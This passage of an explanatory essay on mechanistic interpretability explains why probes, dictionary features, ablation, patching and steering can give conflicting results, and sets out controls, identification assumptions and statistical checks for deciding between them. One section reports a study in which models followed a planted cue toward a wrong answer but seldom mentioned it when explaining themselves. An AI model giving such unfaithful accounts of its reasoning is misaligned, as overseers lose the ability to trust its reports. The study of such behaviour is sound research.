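# Criteria for deciding which interpretability method to trust when results conflict

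## What probes, dictionary features and interventions measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. A network learns its behaviour from data, and its developers do not write the steps it follows, so researchers have to infer those steps from the numbers it computes. They have several methods for this, which sometimes give opposite answers to the same question. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites cases in which different approaches to the same phenomenon led to different interpretations.

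### One prompt inside a transformer

A language model that has learned English grammar should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, here the five words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector at that position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position ("cabinet") into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token position for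 a given input.

Attention is the only route between positions. The information that "keys" is plural therefore has to travel from the second word to the fifth through at least one attention head. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced that journey in Pythia-1b, a small open model with 16 layers, eight attention heads per layer and activations of 2,048 numbers. They scored the model by its agreement gap. For this prompt the gap is

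$$G = \log \frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})}$$

and over 192 pairs of test sentences it averaged +3.48, which makes the correct verb roughly 32 times as probable as the wrong one. A log ratio suits the purpose better than a raw probability. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out, the same internal contribution can move a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

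### Methods that only observe

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property of the input from activations. To look for grammatical number, the researcher runs the model on many prompts with singular and plural subjects, records the activation $h$ at one layer and position (say layer 8, at "cabinet"), and labels each activation with the number of its subject. Training finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on prompts outside the training set, where guessing scores 50% if the two classes are equally common. High accuracy means that grammatical number is decodable at that layer and position, whether or not the network uses it.

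Some of that accuracy may come from the probe itself, since a classifier with 2,048 weights can learn many arbitrary labellings. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) controls for this in its agreement probes by training a second probe on labels that depend only on the last token, so that every prompt ending in "cabinet" gets the same label whatever its subject. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's, and a probe with low selectivity is poor evidence about the network.

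A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small separate model that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each of those directions is a dictionary feature. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of strengths, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$, and training minimises

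$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor, the second when many features are active at once.

The result for each token is a strength for every feature, nearly all of them zero. The features start without names, and people name them by looking at where each one is active. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, did this for agreement in Pythia-70M, a six-layer relative of Pythia-1b. They compared each feature's strengths on singular and plural nouns using Cliff's delta, a statistic that equals 1 when every plural value exceeds every singular one, −1 when the reverse is true, and a value in between when the groups overlap. One feature seemed to mark plural nouns in general and another only plural nouns for people, such as "children", so a dictionary can divide what a probe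 measures as a single property.

A dictionary also omits some of the information a model uses. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Training a probe or a dictionary does not change the network or its output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) therefore class sparse autoencoders as correlational in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, and Sharkey and colleagues class probes the same way.

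### Methods that change the network as it runs

Ablation, activation patching and steering are interventions, and they share a scheme that Mueller and colleagues write as an indirect effect. The researcher measures some score $m$, such as the agreement gap, on an ordinary run with input $x$. Then comes a second run on the same input, in which the researcher sets a component $V$, whose natural value is $v$, to some other value $v'$:

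$$IE = m(V = v \mid X = x) - m(do(V = v') \mid X = x)$$

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed. Everything then depends on the choice of $v'$.

In ablation, the researcher removes a component or direction, or replaces it with an uninformative value such as zero or its average over many inputs, and measures the change in output. To ablate a single direction $\hat{w}$, such as one found by a probe, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it: $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\hat{w}$. When Yao and colleagues set one attention head in layer 13 to its average, the agreement gap fell from +3.48 to +1.15. They express the fall as a share of the original gap, (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48 = 67%, and call this share the head's necessity.

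Ablation needs a control, just as probing does, because almost any disturbance does some damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image network, provides one by estimating how much of the effect any change of the same size at the same place would cause.

Activation patching, which some authors call an interchange intervention, replaces an activation from one run with the activation from a run on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's procedure, a researcher would run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save its activations, then run it on "The key to the cabinet" and overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one. The prompts differ only in the number of the subject, so if the preferred verb moves from "is" towards "are", the patched activation carries something that depends on that difference. For the layer 13 head,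 patching moved the gap from +3.48 to −1.25, while changing the subject itself would have moved it to −3.48. The head therefore accounts for 68% of the full distance, which Yao and colleagues call its sufficiency. Ablation and patching agree closely here.

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction $r$ to activations to change the output: $h' = h + kr$. The result is again a change in the output, but it depends on the strength $k$, which researchers set by convention. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) bases $k$ on the distance between the average activations of two groups of prompts. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, bases it on the highest activation of the steered feature and acknowledges that such steering can take the network outside the states that ordinary inputs produce.

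When Solinsky and Pakhomov increased the strength of one feature on the last token of prompts like "The dogs that the woman sees", Pythia-70M strongly and consistently favoured plural verbs. On unaltered prompts, however, the feature's strength followed the grammatical number of "woman". They concluded that the model does not use the feature for the agreement they were studying. Steering had shown how the feature can affect the output, but not what it ordinarily does.

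### How the results come to conflict

If a probe predicts almost perfectly from layer 8 whether the subject is singular or plural, but ablating the probe's direction leaves the verb unchanged, one explanation is that the information is present but the model doesn't use it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that in Pythia-70M, more features mark plural nouns than affect the verb. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a weaker form of this pattern in a true-or-false task. Ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6% of answers, compared with 13 to 27% for features that both the probe and the model relied on and 1% for random features.

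When a probe succeeds but ablating what it reads doesn't change the output, the network may not use the property, but it may also keep a spare copy. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores a property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If the probe uses the first copy, ablation leaves $(0, y)$. If later layers read the second copy, the output doesn't change, although the network depends on $y$ entirely. Jiang saw the same pattern in a small network trained to track whether the count of ones in a string was odd or even, where a new probe fitted after the ablation scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 for the original.

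A dictionary may also show no feature for something that a probe finds easily. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on a particle physics network predicted errors in the reconstructed angle with an AUROC of 0.925. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No single dictionary feature passed the study's validation criteria for the same task. The probe had the advantage of training on the labels and being able to combine all 256 dimensions of the activation.

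Sharkey and colleagues give several possible causes for the missing feature. The network may not divide the subject up as people do, the dictionary may be too small, or the text used to train the dictionary may be too narrow. Dictionaries trained on general pretraining text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat-formatted text had one. Cirillo and colleagues note that nothing guarantees a dictionary will contain the concept a researcher is looking for. A concept's absence from the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

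Two interventions can also disagree. Suppose two attention heads both carry the plural signal and either is enough to produce "are", which Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR gate. Ablating one head on "The keys to the cabinet" leaves the verb unchanged, so the head looks dispensable. Patching its plural signal into "The key to the cabinet" changes the verb to "are", so the same head looks decisive. If the verb needed both signals, an AND gate, ablating either head would break the agreement, while patching in only one would leave the verb unchanged. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised network that a component can be sufficient under patching while no single component is necessary under ablation, and reports the same combination in a trained network.

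Real networks have such redundancy. Some attention heads do little until a researcher ablates another head, and then perform part of its function. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this made up for about 70% of the loss, so ablation would show less than a third of the original head's contribution. *Many Are My Names* gives redundancy as a reason to prefer steering, because adding a signal still works when several components carry the same one.

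The effect of intervening on a single feature can depend on whether the intervention raises or lowers it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found it easier to make Pythia-70M treat a plural subject as singular, by lowering a plural feature, than to make it treat a singular subject as plural by raising that feature. They suggest that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. If so, removing the feature should have a large effect on "The keys" and very little on "The key", and two laboratories using different prompts could publish opposite findings about it.

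### Why a criterion is needed

The direct way to settle a conflict between two methods would be to compare both results with the network's true mechanism. Researchers can do this when they built the mechanism in themselves, by setting the weights by hand, compiling a known program into them, or enforcing a chosen structure during training. When a network learned freely from data, its true mechanism is unknown, and the methods are meant to discover it.

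The network's behaviour also cannot be used to check which method is right, because different mechanisms can produce much the same behaviour. Pythia-1b handled 99.0% of Yao and colleagues' sentence pairs correctly after 2,000 steps of training and 94.8% at the end. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all of the number information. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important, a change that could not have been detected from the accuracy scores alone.

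Sharkey and colleagues recommend that when a second method yields a different description, researchers treat the original hypothesis as refuted and go back a step. This is sound advice for someone still building an explanation, but it doesn't help a reader decide which measurement to believe.

A sensible first step is to check whether the two results conflict at all, since an ablation and a patch on an OR gate can give different results that are both correct. If they do conflict, the most common proposal is to rank interventions above correlations. This does not help when both results are interventions, and it explains little about why a probe and an ablation differ. The next step is therefore to write both results as claims about one causal model and test its predictions, an approach called causal abstraction. An intervention may still have worked by pushing the network into a state it never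 normally reaches, which needs a separate check. The last step is to test whether an explanation predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

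## Checking that two results really conflict

Suppose one team trains a probe that reads grammatical number from layer 8 with 98% accuracy, and writes that the model "represents number at layer 8". A second team finds that an ablation at layer 8 leaves the verb unchanged, and writes that the model does not represent number there. These conclusions contradict each other, but the measurements may not, because the first team measured how well a classifier predicts a label and the second measured a change in the output. A reader can restate each conclusion as the claim its experiment supports. If the restated claims still disagree, the next step is to check whether the difference could come from noise or from a method that reports findings even where there is nothing to find.

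### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy of causal questions. Their running example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. Let $h$ be the activation at some layer, and let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

At the level of association, the question is whether knowing $h$ helps to predict $y$:

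$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

A good probe score supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer's activations $h$, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as the presence of violent words, that affects both $h$ and the response.

At the level of intervention, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary rate of refusal. Ablation, patching and steering all work this way. A difference shows that changing this layer in this way alters refusal on the prompts tested. Other mechanisms may also produce refusal, and the effect may not generalize to new kinds of prompt.

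A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as whether a model that complied with a harmful request on prompt $x_0$ would have refused if $h$ had been $\tilde h$. Joshi and colleagues write the answer as $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$. An average effect doesn't answer this question because it doesn't show how the patch affected each prompt. A patch that raises the refusal rate from 20% to 60% may also turn a few refusals into compliance.

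Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at the level above. Joshi and colleagues add that most "counterfactual" claims in the field are really interventional, because a true counterfactual also needs a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes. That requirement seems too strict for raw activations. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a network's output is fully determined once the input and the intervention are fixed, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the new activation. The requirement does matter when the claim is about a concept. To test what the model would have answered if it had taken the subject to be plural, a researcher has to decide which part of the activation stands for number and what else should stay the same.

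Each level contains many possible questions, so a claim also needs an estimand, which is the exact quantity an experiment is meant to measure. The probe team's estimand is the accuracy of a linear classifier on layer 8 activations over some population of sentences. The ablation team's estimand is the average change in the agreement gap over those sentences when the direction is removed. Two results conflict if they give different values for the same quantity, or if they measure different quantities and one value rules out the other. A probe accuracy of 98% does not rule out an ablation effect of zero, so those two results would not conflict.

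Published wording often obscures what quantity a study estimated. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. They assigned claims to levels of the causal hierarchy based on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They acknowledge that papers may use these verbs by convention, without intending a causal claim, so the count is of possible overstatements. It is still a good reason to check the experiments as well as the abstracts before deciding that two papers disagree.

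### Present, used and computed

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw similar distinctions from the history of neuroscience. Two of their principles separate claims that interpretability papers often conflate. One is that a network may represent information without using it. The other is that showing that a component matters does not show what it does.

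| Claim | Estimand | Typical experiment | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is present | How accurately a classifier can read the concept from the activation | Probe | Whether later layers read it |
| The concept is used | How much the output changes when the concept's value in the activation changes | Ablation or patching | What each component does with it |
| This component computes it | How closely the component's output follows the proposed operation as its inputs vary | Patching the component's inputs and measuring intermediate values | Whether other components do the same work |

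The first claim can be true and the second false, as may be the case at layer 8. The reverse can also happen, since a network may depend on number but store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The third claim can be false when the second is true. The attention head in layer 13 of Pythia-1b had a large effect under both ablation and patching, but a head can have such an effect just by copying number from "keys" to a later position. So one team could be right that this head is the most important one for agreement, and another could be right that an early layer computes number.

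Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating the operation it supposedly performs, then deriving where its effect should appear and which later quantities should and should not change. They illustrate the need for this with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one region of a finch's brain stops its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers its song. Both interventions give correct results. The sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so its effect overstates what the region itself contributes.

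Knowing each part's role also doesn't tell us how the parts depend on one another. When mice plan a movement, a region on each side of the brain holds preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the planning period ended. Together the results suggest that the two halves are partly redundant and that each can restore the other, although the first result alone might suggest that the region is dispensable.

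Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of unit (neuron, dictionary feature, circuit or population of neurons) as a hypothesis to revisit as results come in. Two sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same network may learn different features that span much the same subspace. Their results then conflict when compared feature by feature but match at the level of the subspace. Joshi and colleagues describe the same thing in probes. If a concept occupies several dimensions, probes trained on different datasets can find different directions, each capturing only part of the same representation. The last principle, which underlies the others, is that every finding depends partly on how researchers measured it.

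### The assumptions behind each method

Even with a clear estimand, an experiment supports its conclusion only if its identification assumptions hold. These are the conditions under which the available evidence rules out every value of the estimand but one, making the estimand identifiable. Economists routinely state these assumptions when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should do the same whenever they use causal language, and they list the main assumptions for each method.

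Activation patching depends on three conditions. Circuit completeness means that the chosen components account for all the causal routes to the behaviour. Pathway exclusivity means that the patch does not activate a parallel route that is normally inactive. Metric sufficiency means that the score captures the behaviour in question, as the agreement gap should for verb choice.

For probing followed by ablation, Lin and Liu list causal locality (the concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace), intervention completeness (the ablation removes all of it) and behavioural sufficiency (the change in output comes from removing the concept, not from a side effect). The second team's result at layer 8 depends on the first two. If a new probe can still decode number after the ablation, as happened with parity in Jiang's small network, the ablation was incomplete. The result is then no evidence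 that the model does not use number, and it does not conflict with the probe result.

Two of the listed assumptions apply to causal abstraction, which tests whether a simpler causal model predicts the effects of interventions on the network. The first, alignment faithfulness, is that the match between parts of the network and variables of the simpler model still holds under intervention. The second, optimisation validity, is that the search for that match finds a real one rather than a statistical accident.

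Sparse autoencoder methods also rely on assumptions, including that the dictionary recovers the network's true features and that those features do not split further. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 test in which Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Two papers may therefore name different features in the same model only because their dictionaries differ in size.

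An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how a failure of identification can produce a conflict. A network receives an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is $Y = A \lor B$. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays correct. The circuit containing only $A$ passes perfectly, and so does the circuit containing only $B$, so one team could report that $A$ is the mechanism and another that $B$ is. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size and swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged.

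More interventions help. If the researcher sets $A$ to 0 in the full network, the output still equals $X$, because $B$ carries it. The circuit with only $A$ predicts an output of 0, which is wrong whenever $X = 1$. Setting $B$ to 0 rules out the circuit with only $B$ in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. The two teams had reached different answers using a test that could not distinguish between these circuits.

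### How often papers state their assumptions

To see whether researchers disclose such conditions, Lin and Liu first audited ten papers chosen from four lines of work. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Five papers treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more partly did so. A validation score, such as the size of a patching effect, measures what happened during the intervention, but it doesn't show why the change points to the proposed mechanism rather than another.

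One person coded those ten papers. Two people then independently coded 30 papers, and again neither recorded a dedicated section. They counted 19 papers that used validation scores in place of assumptions under a strict rule for settling disagreements, and 26 under a permissive one. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of papers, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

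The zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would seldom show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The smaller audit searched the main texts, so the claim about missing sections rests mostly on ten papers chosen by hand. Lin and Liu acknowledge that neither sample can be used to estimate how common the practice is across the field.

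They propose that a paper should:

1. say in its abstract whether it claims a cause or an association;
2. name the identification strategy behind any causal claim;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
4. give, for each core assumption, a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it;
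5. explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu concede that sections listing assumptions could become boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to check that the assumptions have substance. Even a dull list would help someone comparing two papers, since many apparent conflicts arise when one paper assumes what the other tested.

### Deciding in advance what would count against a claim

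A researcher who tries several layers, directions and strengths will usually find one that gives an impressive number. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes fixing the controls and decision rules before looking at the data that could confirm the claim. Each positive result then has to exceed a control that resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable in question:

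$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the intervention on the variable and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the control.

The control depends on the claim. If a few components seem to account for an effect, equally important components of the same kind in the same layer should account for less of it. If patching an activation changes the output, a patch from a run with a different value of the variable should change it by a different amount. If a direction predicts the variable, a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels should have a smaller effect.

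Eftekharizadeh tested the idea on self-explanations. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models seldom mentioned the cue when explaining their answers. The study tested whether the computation behind the explanation draws on the cue.

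In the most favourable case, a direction predicted the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is perfect prediction), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels, a control many papers would omit, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but the real intervention and its control changed the activations by different amounts, which could explain the result.

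When an intervention does not beat its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the network's use of the variable is "not established" at that site, with that method and at that strength. The network may still use the variable through an untested route. If one paper reports that a model uses a concept and another reports a failed test, the results conflict only if the second paper tested the same route with enough power to detect the effect reported in the first.

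### Results that appear where there is nothing to find

Some disagreements arise because one method would have given a positive result anyway. For probes, the standard safeguard is the control task, the second set of labels used to compute the selectivity score, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Joshi and colleagues report that a linear probe could read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, with over 97% accuracy, but that probes of similar capacity also did well on random labels, which they could only have memorised.

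Accounting for performance on a control task can reverse the ranking of two probes. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on the control, while another scores 90% and 70%. The first is more accurate, but its selectivity, the difference between its two scores, is 2 points, compared with 20 for the second. Two papers could therefore disagree about where a concept is clearest if one ranks layers by accuracy and the other by selectivity, even if neither contains a mistake.

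A different control replaces the network. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using a standard analysis of the time, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run so many comparisons without correcting for the number that some came out positive by chance. The equivalent test in interpretability is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researcher repeats this for $B$ random networks and computes

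$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied the test to probes for positive and negative sentiment in BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable.

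The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a probe with guessing shows whether the information is there, while comparing it with a random network shows whether training added anything. In an experiment on place names in Pythia-160m, a probe predicted latitude and longitude from the word vectors alone with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing those vectors through randomised layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly, and the gap between the two was statistically clear by the end. One team could therefore report that the model has geographical information before its first layer, and another that it builds the information up in its last layers, and both would have evidence.

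Random baselines matter for interventions too, because causal abstraction methods can produce explanations for random networks. The control should match the claim. Fully random weights test whether training matters, shuffled labels test whether the probe is memorising, and randomising one block of layers tests what that block contributes.

### Whether the difference is larger than the noise

A sparse autoencoder, a learned probe or a circuit search can also give different results when run with a different random seed, the number that determines its starting values and the order of its data. Repeating the analysis with several seeds on one network shows how much the method varies. Retraining the network itself with new seeds shows whether the finding holds for other networks trained the same way. If two papers report different features and each used a single seed, the first thing to check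 is whether either result can be reproduced with other seeds.

Even with fixed seeds, a score from a limited number of prompts is uncertain. Suppose two methods each propose an explanation, and a researcher tests each on 200 independent interventions. The first explanation predicts the outcome correctly in 180 cases and the second in 172, which gives success rates of 0.90 and 0.86. The standard error of the difference is

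$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{200} + \frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.064. The difference of 0.04 could plausibly be anything from −0.024 to 0.104, so these tests do not show which explanation is better. At the same success rates, each explanation would need about 505 interventions before the margin shrank to 0.04.

Testing both explanations on the same interventions can require far fewer interventions, because only the cases on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose the first succeeds where the second fails in 10 cases and the reverse happens in 2. The difference is still 8 out of 200, or 0.04, but the interval narrows to about ±0.034 and excludes zero. If the counts were 20 and 12, the difference would also be 0.04, but the interval would be about ±0.055 and include zero. Readers therefore can't tell from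 the two success rates alone whether a paired difference is real, so a paper also has to report how often the methods disagreed.

These intervals assume that the researcher chose the number of tests beforehand. In practice people watch the results come in, stop when the picture looks clear, or look for more cases like the failures. Asiaee designed Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) for this way of working. It starts by writing the score as an estimand,

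$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[Y(X,I)]$$

where $X$ is an input from a stated population $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention from a stated population $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. CIF then computes a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value together with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The researcher can check after every test and stop at any point without losing the guarantee. When a researcher samples likely failures more often, CIF gives those cases less weight, so that the average still describes the original population.

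Asiaee compares two ways of building the intervals. Hoeffding intervals depend only on the number of tests and the range of the score, which makes them simple and wide. Betting intervals also depend on how much the scores vary. For each candidate value of $\theta$, the procedure places imaginary bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, so the procedure discards any value for which the stake grows that much.

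In one experiment, Asiaee used several methods to simplify a small network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced the values of some of the retained units with values from another image, in both the original and the simplified network. The score was the share of tests in which the two networks then gave the same answer.

When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, none of the simplified networks could be shown to agree with the original at least 90% of the time. Asiaee also compared two of the methods on the same tests, one that merges units and one that removes them at random, and estimated a difference of −0.033. The difference had no statistical support under the Hoeffding margin of ±0.067. But the betting margin was ±0.016, which gives an interval that excludes zero. A finding of "no supported difference" can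 therefore result from a cautious interval and is not evidence that two methods perform equally well.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Asiaee tested five proposed circuits of 3 to 13 heads for working out who receives an object in a sentence, and measured how much of the correct behaviour each one restored. The estimates ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. The Hoeffding margin after 2,000 tests was about 0.070, too wide to separate any of the circuits. The betting margin was about 0.005, narrow enough to separate the lowest estimate from the highest, but not to rank the circuits with 9, 11 and 13 heads, which scored 0.970, 0.971 and 0.972.

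Some results differ widely because they estimate different quantities. One simplified digit network agreed with the original in 69% of tests when each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, and in 99% when the chance was 10%. Two laboratories could publish those figures for the same explanation and both be correct, because they sampled different populations of interventions. The choice of score also mattered. Under heavy swapping, one measure of agreement gave 0.674 and another gave 0.578, with intervals that did not overlap.

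Testing many candidates also produces false differences. If a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small at the 5% level and none of them matters, about seven will look important by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, which widens every confidence interval.

None of this helps if the test cannot distinguish between the candidates. Asiaee describes CIF as a tool for estimation, not identification. In the network with two copying nodes, running the original test ten thousand more times would still give both one-node circuits a perfect score.

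## Ranking interventions above correlations

Suppose the first team takes its probe result to show that the model uses grammatical number at layer 8, and the second takes its ablation result to show that it doesn't. The most common proposal for deciding between them is to rank evidence from interventions above evidence from correlations when the question is what a network uses. This rule favors the ablation result unless someone finds a fault in it.

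The reason for the rule is that a probe score cannot show what later layers do with the information, because it doesn't depend on them. The activations at layer 8 come from the prompt and the layers up to that point. If someone replaced every later layer with random weights, the probe would still score 98%, although the model could no longer choose a verb. The result of an ablation does depend on the later layers. An ablation holds the prompt and the weights fixed and changes one activation, so any change in the output must have come through that activation.

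The ranking covers only questions about use. Whether number is present at layer 8 remains a question for the probe.

### Early evidence for the rule

Much of the early case for this ranking came from two 2020 papers, which used models that are now of historical interest. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task, then probed for tense using sentences in both tenses. On one type of network, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after training on the same amount of mixed-tense text, while guessing would score 50%.

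Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. On the full dataset, starting the same type of network from random word vectors instead lowered the tense score from 82.5% to 61.4%. A network can therefore contain information that its own task did not require.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this observation into a test in *Amnesic Probing*. The researcher first checks that a probe can read a property, then removes the property from the activations and measures how much the model's performance on its main task drops. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of directions chosen at random and measures the drop again. Finally, the researcher gives the model the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrains the output layer to see whether performance recovers.

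The procedure for removing a property was to train a linear probe, project out the directions it used, train a new probe on what was left, and repeat until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. It was applied to the last layer of BERT, just before the model predicts a word.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
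|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes predicted where phrases start and end far more accurately than guessing, which scores about 59%, yet removing either property did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal across the six properties they tested, though six are too few to rule one out.

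The top row shows a weakness of the test. Removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions hurt performance almost as much. Very little of the drop can therefore be credited to grammar in particular.

The phrase results also hold only for the setting in which the researchers obtained them. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The researchers also suggest that earlier layers may use phrase boundaries even if the last layer does not. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore evidence only that the model does not use the information at the site and in the setting tested.

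A later replication, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), found the same overall pattern, with slightly different numbers. It also replaced the repeated removal of probe directions with two methods meant to remove less unrelated information.

### Why the best probe need not be the best lever

Many interventions use a direction found by a probe. This assumes that the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for changing it, and a two-dimensional case shows how this assumption fails.

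Let each activation have two coordinates. The average plural activation minus the average singular one is $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$, so the classes differ in the first coordinate and not in the second. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, which means that they nearly always rise and fall together:

$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

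If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with this covariance, the best linear probe is the Fisher discriminant:

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

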